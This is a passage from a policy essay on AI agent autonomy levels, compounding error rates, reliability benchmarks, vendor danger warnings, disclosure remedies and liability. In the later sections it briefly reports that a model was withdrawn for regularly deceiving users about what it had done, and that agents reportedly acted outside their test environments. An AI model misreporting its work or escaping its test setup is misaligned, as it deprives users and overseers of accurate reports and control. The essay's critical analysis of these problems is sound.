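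Feng and colleagues suggest that outside organisations issue autonomy certificates to make the levels harder to exaggerate. A developer would submit its agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the certifier would test the agent and set the highest level at which it may operate. Changing the model, its tools or its working environment could invalidate the certificate.

They also propose a test that connects autonomy with reliability. The tester first runs the agent alone and sees whether it reaches a chosen success rate. If it doesn't, the tester allows approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it does. The agent's level depends heavily on the chosen rate. An agent that completes 85% of tasks alone would pass as Level 5 if the required rate were 80%, but not if it were 95%. A certificate that gave only the level would therefore omit the success rate, which is the figure a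 buyer most needs.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to help companies assess agents they build, with stricter controls at higher levels. It cites the driving levels as evidence that such a scale can support regulation. The driving levels are less encouraging as a check on advertising, since Tesla named a Level 2 system "Full Self-Driving" after SAE International had published them.

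### How 98% becomes 67%

An accurate success rate for one step can mislead people about the whole task. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 98% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
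| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The agent would have to get about 99.7% of steps right to succeed on 95% of 20-step tasks. At 98%, it would fail about a third of them instead of a twentieth. A buyer who sees "98%" and "99.7%" in two advertisements may still think the products are nearly the same.

The calculation can be too pessimistic. An agent that finds and fixes half of its mistakes raises its success rate per step from 98% to 99%, and its chance of completing 20 steps from 67% to 82%. A claim that a model verifies its own work therefore needs to include the share of mistakes it fixes. Mistakes may also cluster in a few difficult tasks. At the extreme, an agent that failed every step of 2% of tasks and no steps of the others would also average 98% per step, but would complete 98% of its tasks.

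In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all from Google, measured how much consistency matters. They wrote 544 questions that they expected people to find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variations. They asked 18 models each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers.

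| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The first five rows show the five best models, which averaged 86% when they had to be right on every try. Claude Fable 5.2 came ninth. It trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by about four points on single tries and by almost 19 when every try had to be right.

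If every answer had been independent, the five best models would have averaged only about 60% on the stricter measure. They did much better because each model's mistakes clustered on certain questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. A user who checks an answer by asking again may therefore get the same wrong answer and trust it more.

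Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and they tested single answers without tools, not agents, so these figures don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. Individual volunteers with pen and paper were right 91% of the time on the original question in each group, even though the researchers had already dropped questions that fewer than three of the four volunteers could answer. On single tries, the best models are not obviously less reliable than a person.

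Their mistakes are harder to predict, however. The categories of question that people found easier tended to be harder for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had much more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, and visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. Someone who watches an assistant solve a difficult logic puzzle will naturally expect it to count six keys on a ring correctly, and so may trust it most on the tasks where it needs checking. An agent that works by looking at a screen may make visual mistakes in the middle of a task that otherwise goes well.

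### Where the comparison with cars holds

Supervising an agent can be as tedious as supervising a car, because most of the time nothing goes wrong. Companies usually explain what to watch for somewhere other than in their advertisements. Microsoft (2026), for example, publishes a note for individual users on how Copilot works, but on a support page they have little reason to open.

The supervision an agent needs is harder to describe than the supervision a Level 2 driving system needs, because it varies by task. A driver using a Level 2 system must watch the road on every trip. A person using an agent might sensibly let it rename photographs unsupervised, glance at a draft email and check every digit of a bank transfer, so no single label can cover all three jobs. OpenAI's phrase about oversight "appropriate to the task" allows for this, but customers can't judge what is appropriate unless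 they know how often the agent fails at each kind of task.

Agents can be easier to supervise than partly automated cars in one respect. A driver has seconds to correct a car, whereas an office worker can often check an agent's document the next morning and undo any mistakes. Checking later doesn't help if the agent has already paid the wrong person or sent a confidential file to a customer.

AI models also change faster than cars. On the stricter measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, OpenAI's flagship model improved from 83.4% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to 92.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra, which Kelly and colleagues had tested by November. Anthropic's improved from 49.7% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% with Fable 5.2. An exaggerated claim may come true within months. A regulator that took almost five years to deal with a product name, as California did with "Autopilot", would be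 judging a product that customers could no longer buy. But new models can introduce new faults, so even careful tests from last month may no longer be useful.

Harm caused by an agent can be harder to notice than a car crash, and its cause can be difficult to trace. Suppose a dot sends a family's application to the wrong landlord, and they lose the flat they wanted. The family may have given unclear instructions, the model may have confused two addresses, or a connected app may have supplied the wrong one. They may never learn that the application went astray and assume that the landlord chose someone else.

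Business customers have an advantage over car buyers and individual subscribers because they can test a model on their own work before they depend on it. The software company Box did this with GPT-6 Astra. In a testimonial published by OpenAI, a Box executive praised the model for declining to state conclusions that the documents didn't support, and for being more than 10% less likely to make confidently incorrect assertions. OpenAI picked this quotation to sell the product, so it evidently thinks some businesses will pay for caution. The testimonial doesn't give the original error rate, so the improvement could be small in absolute terms. A fall from 20% to 18%, for example, would be a 10% reduction.

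Individuals and the people on the other side of a transaction, such as a job applicant whose form an agent misreads, can't easily run an evaluation like Box's. Even if large customers test carefully, everyone else could still be exposed unless developers sell the same improved model to all customers.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

AI companies often publicise the dangers of their own products, which sellers don't usually do and which seems inconsistent with an incentive to encourage overtrust. Anthropic's product page warns that people could misuse a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build dangerous bioweapons. On the page where it sells GPT-6 Astra to businesses, OpenAI says the model is its first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under its own safety framework.

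Some of these warnings are probably sincere, because the companies have restricted their products in ways that advertising alone wouldn't require. Anthropic automatically sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, which annoys customers with legitimate questions. OpenAI left Astra switched off by default for its enterprise customers at launch.

It is also plausible that companies warn about their models' dangers for commercial reasons. A warning that a model could break into computer networks suggests to buyers that it is very good with computers. The same warning can attract regulators' sympathy, investors' money and customers' curiosity. An executive can be sincerely worried about a product and also notice that expressing that worry helps sell it.

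Whatever the motive, these warnings are mainly about a model's power, but customers need to know how reliable it is. A model may be able to find a flaw in a bank's software and still miscount the items on an invoice. The warning could even increase overtrust if buyers assume that a model this dangerous must be able to handle invoices. Researchers could test this by showing people a product page with or without the danger warning, then counting how many of the model's errors each group catches.

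OpenAI has also warned publicly about reliability. On September 28, 2026, it announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Users who rely on an agent's own report of its work can't detect this kind of deception. OpenAI lost a product by disclosing the problem, but the announcement also helped executives reassure customers a day later that dots would use the better-behaved GPT-6 Astra.

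Larger companies tend to be less forthcoming about such faults. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users didn't intend. The study leaves out several leading developers that were unlisted, so it doesn't contradict the public warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it.

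### Remedies and the incentives they change

Developers can now choose which test results to advertise. Requiring them to publish the same reliability figures for every model would remove that choice. The figures should include consistency over repeated tries and the share of long tasks that end in an error the agent didn't report. Developers would try to train for the test, but testers can make this harder by keeping questions secret, as Kelly and colleagues do with 432 of their 544.

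Mandatory disclosure has changed companies' behaviour in another field. After British listed companies had to start reporting their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, they cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, according to research cited by Saeri and colleagues. An AI system's reliability is harder to measure than emissions because it depends on the task, so a regulator might start by requiring disclosure for a few common uses, such as paying invoices or summarising medical notes.

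Outside testing gives buyers more reason to believe published figures because it counters the seller's incentive to exaggerate results that nobody else can check, like those from OpenAI's internal benchmark. It works best if someone other than the developer chooses and pays the tester, because a tester that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Requiring a certificate before sale would give regulators the kind of influence that European authorities had over Tesla's product name. It would also delay releases, and with models improving this quickly, a six-month wait could keep customers on a less reliable version.

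An easier remedy is to state the limits next to the claim. If OpenAI advertises that a dot can request refunds, it could say alongside the claim how often those requests contain a mistake. Sellers could then no longer benefit from making a bold claim and putting the disclaimer far away. The evidence from cars suggests that a vague addition such as "(Supervised)" would achieve little, and that a short reminder at the moment of decision works better. When an agent asks for approval, it could show its error rate for that type of action.

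None of these remedies makes the developer pay when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost customers and bystanders $5 million a year, and its developer could halve those losses by spending $1 million. The improvement would prevent $2.5 million in losses, but a developer that bears a tenth of them would save only $250,000, so it has no financial reason to make the improvement unless customers will pay more for it. The spending would save the developer money only if it bore more than 40% of the losses. If it bore all of them, customers could have too little reason to supervise the agent.

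The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks existing law should determine liability for what AI agents do, at least for now. On September 25, 2026, he said it wasn't time for new laws on agents and criticised companies for describing them as if they were people in order to avoid liability. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he argued, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports these remarks and a formal FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments. This is a noticeable change of emphasis from less than a year earlier, when the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, partly to avoid burdening AI innovation.

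Ferguson's comparison of an agent to a tool rules out blaming the agent, but it doesn't settle which company should pay. If an airline has an agent answer customers and the agent misleads them, the airline used the tool but another company built it. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that businesses will need detailed records of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits applied. That puts pressure on the business using the agent, but on the developer only if business customers respond by demanding that it provide better evidence or share the risk.

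Developers' terms also shift responsibility to users. When OpenAI revised ChatGPT's terms on legal and medical advice, Oliver Roberts, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, called the change "just a shift in liability" and doubted whether it would be enough in court. A bystander who never accepted the terms can still sue the developer. But Anthropic's consumer terms require customers to cover the company's losses from claims arising out of their use of the product, including actions the product takes for them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require this only of businesses and other organisations. Few individuals could afford to repay a large judgment, so the clause may do more to deter complaints than to recover money.

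An injured person would also need to find out what the agent did. Dots run on OpenAI's computers, so the company probably holds much of the record, as Tesla held the data on George McGee's inattentive driving. A right to see those records would help people prove who caused a loss, whichever company the law eventually holds responsible.
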